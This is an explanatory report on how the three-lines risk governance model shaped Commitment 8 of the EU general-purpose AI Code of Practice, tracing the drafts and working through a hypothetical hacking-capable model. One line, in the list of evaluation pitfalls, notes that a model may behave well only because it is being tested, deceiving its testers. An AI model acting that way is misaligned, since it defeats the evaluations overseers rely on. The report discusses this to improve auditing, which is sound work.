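*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on 50 practices for "AGI labs", companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, 25 of them from AGI labs and the rest mainly from universities, think tanks and non-profits.

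| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Respondents | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team, independent of senior management and reporting to the board | 86.3% | 51 | 1.29 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 | 1.38 |

Fewer people responded to the last two questions, and about a tenth of those who did answered "I don't know". This is why these questions have lower agreement rates despite their higher average scores.

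Support for the three structures was ordinary for the survey, in which an average of 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each practice. Testing models for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, had 98 percent support. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the survey's abstract wording made it easier to agree. Respondents could endorse an audit team, for example, without being told its budget or whether it could delay a launch.

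Respondents at AI companies supported internal audit less than the others did (1.12 against 1.55) and a board risk committee more (1.61 against 1.08). With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant. The sample also favoured specialists whom the survey team already knew, and it largely left out people from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of managing dangerous technology. The survey had no question about the three-lines model as a whole, but one respondent proposed it when asked about missing practices.

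### How the idea entered policy

On 21 May 2024, during the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight commitments. Under the sixth, companies are to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Under the seventh, they are to be open with the public about how they do this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

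The Seoul text does not mention the three lines, boards, risk officers or auditors. A company could satisfy the sixth commitment by adopting Schuett's full scheme or by giving one safety director a staff and a budget. Even so, leading developers had publicly accepted that they should decide who is responsible for severe risks and pay for the work. Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the EU Code later covered the same two subjects, responsibilities and resources, in much more detail.

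In Japan, a study group at the University of Tokyo applied the three-lines model more directly. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, put the department that develops and operates an AI system in the first line, the risk management department in the second, and internal audit in the third. They also applied the model to companies that use AI, where the first line is the department that relies on the system. They wrote that a company that both builds and uses a system should be audited from both perspectives. This is relevant to AI developers that use their own models for research, though the group focused mainly on systems that classify and predict, and discussed generative AI only in an appendix.

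American guidance adopted almost all of Schuett's scheme. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to consider three lines, led by the head of research, the chief risk officer and the chief audit executive. They differ from Schuett on safety researchers, allowing the technical safety and security teams to join the second line. This seems better, provided those teams do not also report to the head of research.

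None of these documents required anyone to adopt the model. Schuett did not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and noted in the revised paper on internal audit that the EU's planned Code of Practice might include rules on it.

### Doubts about the transfer from banks

A bank can limit a trading desk to €200 million of securities and measure its holdings every day, but AI developers have no comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, and little historical data to estimate it from. Schuett concedes that findings from other industries may not apply to AI, because AI companies focus on research and their technology creates a broader range of risks.

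The model's supporters can reply that it divides duties between people and does not require a common measure of risk. The conflict of interest is also much the same for a research leader who wants to launch an AI model as for a trader who wants to keep a profitable holding, and in both cases someone else should check the decision.

This reply works better for some parts of the model than for others. A laboratory can copy a bank's reporting lines fairly easily. Its risk department will find the daily checks harder to copy, because a bank's risk staff can value securities themselves, while a laboratory's would have to design and run their own tests of the AI model. Those tests require skilled researchers, computing power and access to the AI model before release.

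In 2022, Schuett found that risk departments at big technology companies dealt mostly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, and rarely with harm to society. He recommended widening their remit instead of creating a separate AI risk team, because a separate team could blur responsibility. The wider remit matters more than how the company is organised, because a department that considers only the company's own losses could follow the model fully and still ignore most of the harm.

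A further doubt is whether auditors can judge model evaluations, the tests that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities. Schuett lists four ways in which these tests can mislead, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- The developer may never have tested for some capability. Auditors can examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results from the laboratory may not hold in the real world. Auditors can try to predict later results from early ones and see how well they do.
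- The people who built the model may interpret its results too kindly. Auditors can sit in on the discussions and challenge them.
- A model may behave well only because it is being tested. Auditors with enough technical skill can run experiments to see whether it deceives its testers.

An experienced auditor with no background in AI could do much of the first and third tasks, but the second and fourth are research. Schuett acknowledges that no audit method for frontier AI existed at the time, and that any method might soon be out of date because safety practices were changing quickly.

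Ema and colleagues offer a partial answer by separating audits of an AI system from audits of the organisation that provides it. Auditors who cannot examine the system can still check the organisation's controls. At a frontier developer, they could confirm that the company ran every test its safety framework required and that the results reached the people who decided on the launch, but not that the tests would have detected the danger. Ema and colleagues warn that the public may expect an audit of the controls to guarantee that the system is safe. Directors could make the same mistake, and a favourable report would then make them overconfident.

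A laboratory with a few dozen researchers may see no sense in building a risk department and an audit department. Schuett says it can instead give risk duties to people in existing teams and make at least one person responsible for internal audit. The 2020 revision of the model makes this easier because it lets companies combine the first two lines.

For the companies that the EU's systemic-risk rules cover, finding the right auditor is probably harder than paying for one, since a company that can pay for a training run above 10²⁵ operations can afford an auditor. According to Ema and colleagues, an AI audit requires knowledge of auditing, the industry, IT, AI, ethics and law. A single person is unlikely to have all of it, so they expect teams to do the work. A lone auditor at a small laboratory would have to hire outside specialists or, more cheaply, ask the researchers under review to explain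 their own tests.

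## November 2024 to July 2025: how the duty changed between drafts

The three drafts that preceded the final EU Code differed in how much of the three-lines model they asked of AI developers, and in whether they asked as much of small laboratories as of large ones. The first draft, published in November 2024, called for someone to be responsible at executive level and on the board. The second, five weeks later, added a chief risk officer and internal audit, and cited the three-lines model by name.

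### The drafters and the commenters

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Working Group 4 dealt with governance, including the allocation of responsibility. Marietje Schaake chaired it, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening event on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and model providers had their own workshop on 23 October.

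The chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also met members of the European Parliament and, through the AI Board, representatives of the member states. The Commission's timeline lists a briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024 and a session with Parliament on 11 December, about a week before the second draft came out.

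The totals don't show how many people commented on responsibility allocation, because respondents could skip any question. The survey form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let respondents rate each measure on a four-step scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it almost as it was. They had 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, to explain their rating of the governance measures, compared with 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright. Anyone with a longer argument about board structures could attach a document.

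The AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential, but some organisations published their own comments. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, for example, called the second draft a significant improvement but criticised its ambiguous language and the procedural hurdles to more diverse participation. The main public record of what commenters wanted on responsibility allocation is the chairs' short summaries. These refer only to "stakeholders", so readers cannot tell whether a request came from a provider, a civil society group or a government.

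The wider dispute is better documented. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), companies argued that the Code should not impose obligations beyond those in the Act, while civil society organisations wanted stronger measures, such as mandatory external assessments. Companies could easily make this objection to rules about boards and auditors, since Article 55 mentions neither.

### The four texts compared

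The duty was Measure 15, "Systemic risk ownership", in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It became Commitment 14, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), then Commitment II.10 in the third draft. It is Commitment 8 in the final text, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

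| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities named | Addressing the risks; overseeing them | Risk-producing work; overseeing, implementing and supporting risk management; independent assurance | Oversight; ownership; support and monitoring; assurance | The same four |
| Who holds them | Executives and the board | Management body in both functions; product, development and other operational teams | Management body in both functions; operational teams; internal and external assurance providers, where available | The same five levels |
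| Board committee | An example | An example, in a suggested indicator | Part of the standard arrangement | Part of the standard arrangement, but other independent bodies may replace it |
| Risk officer | Not mentioned | Chief risk officer or equivalent, in a suggested indicator | An executive who does not run research or products; chief risk officer is an example | At least one such executive; chief risk officer is an example |
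| Internal audit | Not mentioned | Reports directly to the overseers on the board, in a suggested indicator | Part of the standard arrangement; independent of the executives | Part of the standard arrangement, "or equivalent" |
| Smaller firms | Open question | Separate indicators for SMEs | Simpler arrangement for SMEs | Simpler arrangement for SMEs and SMCs |
| When the measure counts as fulfilled | Not specified | Not specified | If the Signatory follows one of four outside frameworks or the standard arrangement | If the Signatory follows the standard arrangement |

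The text became more detailed but also gave Signatories more freedom. Measure 15 had about a hundred words and its successor, Measure 8.1, has about six hundred, but most of the added words describe an arrangement that a Signatory may decline to adopt. The first draft was vague and gave companies no way to be sure they had done enough.

### November and December 2024: from two levels to three lines

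Under the first draft, Signatories would allocate responsibility and resources at executive level for addressing systemic risks, and at board level for overseeing them, "such as by establishing a risk committee". The chairs asked in the draft whether the duty should depend on a provider's size and whether they should give more examples of how to fulfil it.

A neighbouring measure required a yearly assessment of whether the company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The results would go to the board, but the chairs did not specify who should carry out the assessment, so the managers the board was supposed to supervise might have written the report.

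Judging by the chairs' explanation in the second draft, some commenters on the first draft wanted language that fitted different kinds of organisation, while others suggested a healthy risk culture and robust oversight measures, such as an internal audit function. The chairs tried to satisfy both groups. They replaced "board" with "management body" and merged the separate executive and board measures so that the commitment would also suit companies without that division. They cited the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent for the new term.

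They also added key performance indicators (KPIs), meant to help track whether a company was meeting its commitments. For companies larger than SMEs, these drew on the three-lines model and cited the IIA. Such a company would have:

- a chief risk officer or equivalent, with a sufficiently well-staffed risk function;
- a subset of the supervisory function, for example an audit or risk committee, with the job and the resources to oversee risk management;
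- an internal audit function that reports directly to those overseers.

An SME needed only one executive responsible for risk management, with enough staff, time and support. Some members of its supervisory function had to oversee the work.

The indicators for larger companies did not identify the executives who should own systemic risk, although the commitment itself mentioned the parts of the organisation whose core business may produce it. A developer could have met every indicator with a chief risk officer, a committee and an audit team, even if its head of research had no defined responsibility for the dangers of a new model. The indicators also did not prevent the chief risk officer from running research.

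The second draft called for overseers to have at least all the information that the company documented for the AI Office or national authorities, a higher standard than in any later version. The third draft dropped this minimum from the commitment and simply listed "access to information and knowledge" among the resources that responsible people should receive.

### March 2025: indicators give way to a presumption

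Some commenters found the second draft too prescriptive. The chairs replied in the third draft that this was partly a misunderstanding, because some readers had thought the KPIs were compulsory. The misunderstanding was understandable, because the chairs had called the KPIs "potential" and preliminary but worded them as accomplished facts, for example that the Signatory "has appointed a Chief Risk Officer". A company could not easily tell whether the AI Office would treat a missing risk officer as a breach.

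Another common request was for a list of existing standards that companies could use to demonstrate compliance. The chairs answered both requests by dropping KPIs from the whole Code, stating the general duty, and describing ways of meeting it that would count as sufficient. The wording that presumes fulfilment first appears here. It gives companies certainty if they follow one of the described methods and leaves them free to try others.

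The third draft offered two such routes. A Signatory could adhere to any one of four outside frameworks: the relevant parts of two international risk-management standards (ISO 31000 and the AI-specific ISO/IEC 23894), the relevant part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or the IIA's Three Lines Model. Or it could adopt a standard arrangement of four assignments, one for each responsibility. This arrangement filled the gap in the December indicators by making executives such as the head of research or head of product the owners of the risk. It also barred the executive in charge of support and monitoring from running research or product development.

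The routes were not fully consistent. The IIA lets companies blend the first two lines, so on a literal reading, a developer could have fulfilled the measure by citing the IIA's model while letting its head of research monitor the risks of their own research. That setup would not have met the requirements of the standard arrangement.

The chairs also reduced the checks on whether a company was following its own framework. The second draft had required an assessment six months after a model's release. Internal auditors could carry it out, and the results would go to the supervisory function. Many commenters, "in particular providers", feared paperwork that would do little to reduce risk. The chairs removed the separate assessment and made adherence to the framework part of any update to the report on a model. The third draft still included internal auditors but no longer provided for this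 regular task, which would have suited them.

As in the previous round, the chairs accommodated unusual company structures. They clarified that a suitable council or board could take the place of the supervisory function, and asked for further comments on organisational forms they might have missed.

### July 2025: the last changes

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the final text came out ten weeks late, on 10 July. The four responsibilities and the five levels of the organisation barely changed between drafts. Most of the changes were to the standard arrangement and the conditions for the presumption.

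The final Code drops the third draft's list of outside frameworks, so adhering to the IIA's model or an ISO standard no longer creates a presumption that a Signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1. The commitment also no longer names the three-lines model. Similar lists for resources and risk culture have been removed too, leaving Measures 8.2 and 8.3 without any presumption. The only remaining reference is a general remark in the chapter's recitals that Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions.

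After the removal, a head of research could no longer monitor his or her own work and still benefit from the presumption. The change also took away something commenters had asked for. A company that had already organised itself around an ISO standard now has to compare its structure with the four assignments or explain why that structure is suitable.

The chairs loosened the wording on internal audit between March and July. In March, the audit function had to be "organisationally independent" from the executives, and its work had to follow industry best practice, such as the IIA's auditing standards. The July text allowed an "equivalent" to replace the audit function and dropped the sentence on organisational independence. The company's internal assurance activities only had to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.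 Dropping the independence sentence is probably the most important of the late changes, because the case for internal audit depends on independence.

The chairs also added serious incident response to the risk owners' duties, and gave the executive in charge of support and monitoring the added duty of risk assessments. But they deleted the statement that a central risk function supports this executive, and allowed several people to share the post.

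In the second and third drafts, the chairs followed the commitment with a note on what they had changed and why, but the final text has no such notes. In a statement published alongside it, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without connecting either to Commitment 8. They gave no reason there for dropping the list of frameworks or for the new wording on audit.

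The first draft's measure did not cover risk culture. The chairs encouraged it in the second draft and made it a duty from the third draft on. The third draft, published in March, also contained a separate commitment that Signatories would not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. In the final version, published in July, non-retaliation became one of seven examples of what may indicate a healthy risk culture. The chairs did not explain this change either, though in their statement they called the existing legal protections for whistleblowers limited and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

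The third draft clarified the rules for small firms. An SME could do without an audit department if its supervisory function periodically assessed the risk processes itself, for instance by approving the assessment of the company's Framework. The final text keeps this option and extends it, along with the other simplifications, to small mid-caps. The general reason, given in a recital, is that providers differ in size and capacity.

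The chairs wrote all this assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned in their closing statement that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the Commission keeps that threshold, the simpler rules may apply to many more companies than the chairs assumed.

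## The final text of July 2025: what each of the four responsibilities requires

The four responsibilities in the final text do not match the organisation's five levels one to one. In the standard arrangement, top executives hold two of the four responsibilities and delegate part of one to operational managers. Assurance can involve people both inside and outside the company.

| Level of the organisation | Part in the standard arrangement |
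|---|---|
| Supervisory function, or another suitable independent body | Oversees the risk processes and receives assurance about them |
| Executive function | Some members own the risks; at least one other member supports and monitors |
| Operational teams | Their managers own parts of the risks |
| Internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function | Provide assurance |
| External assurance providers, such as third-party auditors | Add assurance where appropriate |

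The four responsibilities are a minimum. Measure 8.1 introduces them with "includes", and Samwald and colleagues define "including" in the chapter's glossary as introducing a minimum list that leaves room for more. A Signatory could therefore add a fifth, such as deciding whether to release a model.

That addition would be useful, because none of the four responsibilities explicitly covers the release decision. Under Commitment 4, a Signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Neither that commitment nor Measure 8.1 specifies who decides this. The glossary treats the decision as the last step of "systemic risk assessment", and the risk owners manage the assessment process, so they seem most likely to make it. But a company could also leave the decision to its chief executive or a committee. Either way, the company must explain how it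 reached the decision in its report on the model to the AI Office.

### Oversight

In the standard arrangement, the overseers are a specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk committee or an audit committee. A few directors on a committee can take the time to learn a difficult subject, which a full board rarely does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sets out criteria for grading developers' safety frameworks, prefers a committee devoted to risk but accepts an audit committee. An audit committee usually also handles the company's accounts, so it may have less time for a model launch.

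The committee's task concerns processes, not individual models. On a literal reading, it could do its job by reviewing once a year how the company tests its models, without seeing the results for any of them. This would be weak oversight, because a testing method can look sensible in a policy document and still fail on a particular model. The directors therefore need to look at some real cases.

Measure 8.1 gives the overseers no specific powers. This matters little for a board committee, which can usually draw on the board's powers under company law, including the power to replace the chief executive. It matters more if the provider takes the other option in the standard arrangement and assigns oversight to one or more "suitable independent bodies", such as councils. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI by an international group of experts,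 mentions oversight and advisory committees, trusts and AI ethics boards as bodies that can do this kind of work. Such bodies have only the powers that the company grants them, so if a council can only advise, the executives can reject its advice and release the model anyway. A council like that is hardly a suitable replacement for a board, though the drafters did not define "suitable" here.

The Code also does not define "independent body". The glossary does define "independent external", a term the chapter uses for outside evaluators and security reviewers. Such a person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. This test would make little sense for overseers, because even outside directors receive fees from the company.

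A looser test fits the wording better. Measure 8.1 refers to the supervisory function or "another" suitable independent body, which implies that the supervisory function itself counts as independent. A council should therefore qualify if it is about as independent of the executives as good outside directors would be, but not if the chief executive can appoint and dismiss its members at will.

Company law determines whom the overseers answer to, and in most companies it is the shareholders. If the overseers are a council outside the board, the company has to specify in its own rules whom they answer to.

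### Ownership

In the standard arrangement, the owners are top executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. The argument for choosing them is that they have the authority to reduce the risk. A head of research can pause a training run, change the training data or move engineers onto safety work, while a safety executive with no authority over the training run can only ask for these things. Researchers may also stop worrying about a risk once it belongs to another department. But these owners also have the strongest reason to play the risks down, and the other three responsibilities exist largely to offset that conflict of interest.

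The owners assign "lower-level responsibilities" to operational managers, each of whom oversees part of the business, such as a research domain or a product. In a complex company, these managers may delegate further. The manager of a coding assistant, for example, might have to make sure that its filters catch requests for help with hacking. That manager answers to the head of product, who answers to the supervisory function, which monitors executive decisions. The executives remain the owners because the managers receive only lower-level responsibilities.

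A company may have several risk owners, which can leave gaps in ownership. A model usually passes from the research department to the product department, and for some weeks both may be working on it. Employees may also use a new model long before customers can. Signatories must take into account the models they are developing and using, as well as those on the market, when they write their Framework, so someone should own the risks of internal use too. Schuett had advised developers against splitting ultimate responsibility among several executives. A provider could follow that advice by naming a single owner for each model at each stage, but the standard arrangement does not require this.

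### Support and monitoring

At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", holds this responsibility. That executive must not also run research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk. This is the only explicit ban on combining roles in the standard arrangement.

Supporting might mean helping a research team write risk scenarios, or training managers to recognise warning signs. Monitoring might mean checking that the team ran the required tests and that the safeguards still work three months after release. The two tasks can conflict, because a risk officer who helped design a safeguard may be slow to notice that it is failing.

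The ban is clearly meant to keep the risk officer independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends for the same reason that the executive who keeps the risk management process running should not be the risk owner. But the ban covers only the risk officer's responsibilities, not whom the risk officer reports to. A vice president for safety could comply with it and still depend on the head of research for a budget, a bonus and a promotion. Measure 8.1 also gives the risk officer no right to speak to the board without the other executives present. The supervisory function oversees the risk officer as it does the other executives, but day to day the risk officer will probably answer to the chief executive.

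The ban is also hard to apply to safety research. At many developers, the head of the teams that study how to make models safer may be the best-qualified candidate for the post. That person is literally responsible for research, but the ban concerns activities that may produce systemic risk, and studying safeguards mostly does not. The sensible reading is that a head of safety research may hold the post if he or she does not also run the work that makes models more capable.

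The largest uncertainty concerns risk assessment. By definition, the owners manage the processes for assessing systemic risk. In the standard arrangement, however, the risk officer's duties include "conducting risk assessments". A company could divide the work in several ways:

- The risk officer carries out the whole assessment, including the final judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. This takes the judgement away from the people who want to launch, but it leaves the risk officer monitoring his or her own work, and it leaves the owners with little to own.
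- The owners' teams carry out the main assessment, and the risk officer makes a second one as a check. This is the most thorough option and the most expensive, since both sides need skilled testers and computing power.
- The owners make sure that an assessment takes place and decide what to do about the result, while the risk officer's staff do the testing and analysis.

The last option fits the wording best, because managing a process and conducting an assessment are different activities. As with the first option, though, nobody on the executive side checks the risk officer's analysis, so the people who provide assurance must do it. A company should write down whichever option it chooses. Otherwise the head of research and the risk officer may each assume that the other has looked at a worrying result.

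### Assurance

Assurance is the only one of the four responsibilities for which Measure 8.1 specifies who receives the result. It goes to the supervisory function or another suitable independent body. In the standard arrangement, a "relevant party" such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit holds this responsibility, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent and, where appropriate, external assurance.

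This work also examines the process. Suppose the risk officer's staff conclude that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. The head of internal audit checks whether the company's methods would have detected the ability if the model had it, and doesn't have to repeat the tests to do so. Auditors might look at how the staff chose their tests, whether they had enough time, and whether anyone removed an awkward result before the executives saw it.

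Before a release, Signatories must normally also have independent external evaluators test the model, and they must send any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office. As Schuett had noted, a model can pass outside tests even if its developer neglects its own safety framework. Measure 8.1 gives third-party auditors as its example of external assurance, which suggests that the drafters meant a review of the company.

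The glossary does not define "assurance", and the Code uses the word more loosely elsewhere. Under the heading "Security assurance", an appendix requires Signatories to, among other things, attack their own networks to find weaknesses, pay outsiders who report flaws and test the integrity of their staff. A security team can do most of that itself. If the same loose meaning applied to Measure 8.1, an engineering team's test results might count as assurance. The measure's structure counts against this reading, because the results must go to the supervisory function and concern the adequacy of the whole process.

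In its rules on updating the Framework, the Code of Practice distinguishes adequacy (whether the processes are appropriate for the risks) from adherence (whether the company follows them). Measure 8.1 mentions only adequacy. On a strict reading, an auditor could report that the company has an adequate procedure for testing models without mentioning that the research department ignores it. But the chapter requires every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so the better reading is that assurance covers both, since a procedure that nobody follows does not reduce risk.

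The wording also seems inconsistent about who the holder can be, most likely because of careless drafting. One of the examples is a "relevant sub-committee", but the next sentence refers to the holder as "this individual". A company that chooses a sub-committee could remove the doubt by making its chair personally responsible. The company would also have to decide whether the sub-committee belongs to the executive team or the board, because Measure 8.1 doesn't specify. A sub-committee of executives would be reporting on its members' own work. A sub-committee of the board would be more independent, but it would need staff to do the checking, and its members should not be the directors who hold oversight, because they would then be giving assurance to themselves.

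No rule explicitly prevents an owner or the risk officer from also holding the assurance role, because the ban on combining roles applies only to support and monitoring. But a company that allowed this would have trouble defending its internal assurance as "appropriate", the standard the measure sets, because a head of research, for example, cannot credibly tell the board that the research department manages its risks well.

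### Resources, the Framework and risk culture

A risk officer with two assistants and no access to the model cannot carry out the responsibility, so Measure 8.2 requires providers to allocate appropriate resources. Its list of staff, money, information and computing power is again a minimum. Because the measure covers all four responsibilities, a board committee can also use it to ask for its own advisers or the full test results.

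Computing power is on the list because testing a model can take a lot of it. Staff may have to run the model for hours on one difficult task, repeat the attempt many times and then start again after finding a bug. When every team at a developer wants more chips, a risk department without a guaranteed share may test less than it should.

Measure 8.2 contains no figures, but the chapter is more exact about the teams that evaluate models. Samwald and colleagues require these teams to have:

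- access to the model, including, where it exists, a version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning;
- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- adequate budgets for computing and engineering, and enough staff.

The teams should also combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Ways to show this include three years of work in a directly relevant field or a relevant doctorate.

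If the risk officer's staff conduct the evaluations, they benefit from these standards. The auditors and the board committee have no comparable list. A Signatory must describe in its report on each model what access and resources its evaluation teams had, but it does not have to describe its audit team's budget. The AI Office could ask about that budget, but if it didn't, a company could underfund its auditors for some time before anyone outside noticed.

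The Framework's description of the allocation has to cover "the processes by which systemic risk is assessed and mitigated". An organisation chart would probably not be enough, because it shows only who reports to whom. A more useful description would name, for each process from identifying risks to handling incidents, the post that manages it, the post that checks it and the body that oversees it. It could also answer the questions that Measure 8.1 leaves open, above all who conducts risk assessments and who decides on a release.

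Signatories must keep the description up to date. If a company merges its research and product departments, or its chief risk officer takes charge of a product, the company must write a new version of the Framework and note what changed and why. It must also assess the whole Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) criticised the Code's limits on publishing Frameworks for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of providers' practices.

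Measure 8.3, on risk culture, also requires Signatories to make sure that the responsible people take a "reasoned and balanced approach". Signs of a healthy culture include leaders who explain the Framework to staff and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk management policies work in practice.

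### An example: a model that is good at hacking

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees has adopted the standard arrangement. Its head of research owns the risks of models in development, and its head of product owns the risks of models on the market. A chief risk officer's staff of 40 conducts the risk assessments. A head of internal audit reports to the board's risk committee of three outside directors.

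Under the company's Framework, a model reaches the third risk tier for cyber-attacks if it can break into at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. No earlier model has come close. To allow for errors in testing, the company treats any score of 8 or more as reaching the tier. The Code requires such a safety margin, but the company chooses its size.

During training, the Framework calls for a quick automated test each time the computing power used to train the model doubles. In January, the model breaks into 6 of the 20 networks. The manager of the training run, an operational manager with lower-level ownership, informs the head of research. The testing system also sends the result directly to the chief risk officer, who therefore does not have to rely on the manager to pass it on. The head of research allows training to continue but tightens the security around the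 model, and the company keeps a record of the decision in case the AI Office asks for it.

In March, before the model's release, the risk officer's staff begin the full assessment. They spend 20 business days testing a version without safeguards, and independent external evaluators test it too. Both groups find that it can break into 8 networks, which is within the safety margin.

The head of research objects that the simulated networks have no human defenders, so the score exaggerates what the model could do in the real world. The risk officer replies that real attackers may have better tools than the testers had. If the company could choose its threshold at this point, the head of research might well win the argument. CSET sees value in setting the criteria in advance because this makes it harder for a provider to become more tolerant of risk shortly before a launch. The company could still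 amend its Framework, but it would have to record its reasons and show the new version to the AI Office.

Under the company's own rules, the risk officer can take this kind of disagreement to the risk committee. The directors read the external evaluators' report, question both executives and conclude that the Framework rules out the objection. They do not decide on the release themselves, because they would then be supervising their own decision. The head of research concedes that the risk is not yet acceptable.

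The company now has to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. Engineers train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks and add a system that monitors what users ask. The risk officer's staff then try to get around these safeguards, but break into only 2 networks. The company also prepares a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted security firms, which need the model's hacking skills to find flaws in their clients' systems. The head of research determines that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the risk officer agrees.

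The company has already sent the AI Office its updated Framework, which it approved more than two weeks before the launch. By launch day in May, it also submits a Model Report, along with the external evaluators' report. The Model Report explains why the risk is acceptable, what conditions would make it unacceptable, and how the company decided to go ahead. The account of the decision should mention the dispute between the two executives, though a company might be tempted to describe it briefly. In its work on biological risks, GovAI found that outsiders have a limited view of how providers escalate and respond to worrying findings.

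Meanwhile, the head of internal audit has reviewed the assessment process and found that the staff had the full 20 days for the main tests but only six for testing the safeguards. The audit report goes to the risk committee, which asks the chief executive to give the risk officer more people. The Code does not list this report among the documents that a Signatory must send to the AI Office.

**After release.** In September, criminals steal the login details of one of the vetted security firms. They divide their attack into steps that look like ordinary security work and use the model to enter a hospital group's network and copy patient records. The hospital group's technicians find traces of the model's output and contact the company on a Monday.

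As the owner of released models, the head of product leads the response. He suspends the stolen account that evening and closes the vetted-access programme the next day. Because this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline would have been two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days after that.

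The head of product has an interest in blaming the security firm for losing its password. The chief risk officer checks the response but does not run it. Her staff reopen the risk assessment, because an incident like this may undermine the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. They conclude that those reasons no longer hold for the version with fewer safeguards. The company keeps that version off the market and sends the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of approving the report.

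The auditors look for the cause inside the company and find that the risk officer's staff had tested the public version thoroughly but had barely tested the vetted version. GovAI noticed that evaluations of biological risk have similarly concentrated on standard releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. In this company, it happened because no one had taken responsibility for the vetted version. The head of research had considered it a product and the head of product had considered it an extended test, so neither had asked for a full assessment.

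The head of internal audit reports this to the risk committee. The directors ask why the risk officer's monitoring also missed the gap, and require the executives to assess the Framework again. The revised Framework makes the head of product the owner of every model version that anyone outside the company can use, from the first day of access. The company records the change and the reason in the Framework's changelog and sends the new text to the AI Office.

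## What the final text took from the three-lines model and what it changed

Each of the Code's four responsibilities has a counterpart in the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) 2020 model. The two texts differ most in which roles they separate. The IIA model separates internal audit from management but lets companies merge the first two lines, while the Code separates the risk officer from research and product development and leaves the auditors' independence mostly to the company.

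| Role | IIA model, 2020 | Measure 8.1 and its standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body / oversight | Decides how much risk to accept; oversees risk management; sets up internal audit | A board committee or another independent body oversees the risk processes |
| First line / ownership | Managers who deliver products and services manage the risks | Executives who run research or products manage the risks and the response to serious incidents |
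| Second line / support and monitoring | Expertise, support, monitoring and challenge; companies may blend this with the first line | Support, monitoring and risk assessments, under an executive who does not run research or products |
| Third line / assurance | Internal audit, answering to the governing body, gives assurance and advice on adequacy and effectiveness | An audit head or other "relevant party" gives the overseers assurance on adequacy |
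| External assurance providers | Add assurance where the law requires it or the company's leaders ask for it | Add assurance "as appropriate" |

### Evidence of borrowing

In the final text, neither Commitment 8 nor the chapter's glossary names the three-lines model, but two earlier drafts did. The December 2024 draft cited the IIA, and the March 2025 draft listed the IIA's model among the frameworks that would satisfy the measure. The four responsibilities' resemblance to the model is not a coincidence, since they first appeared under their present names in that March draft.

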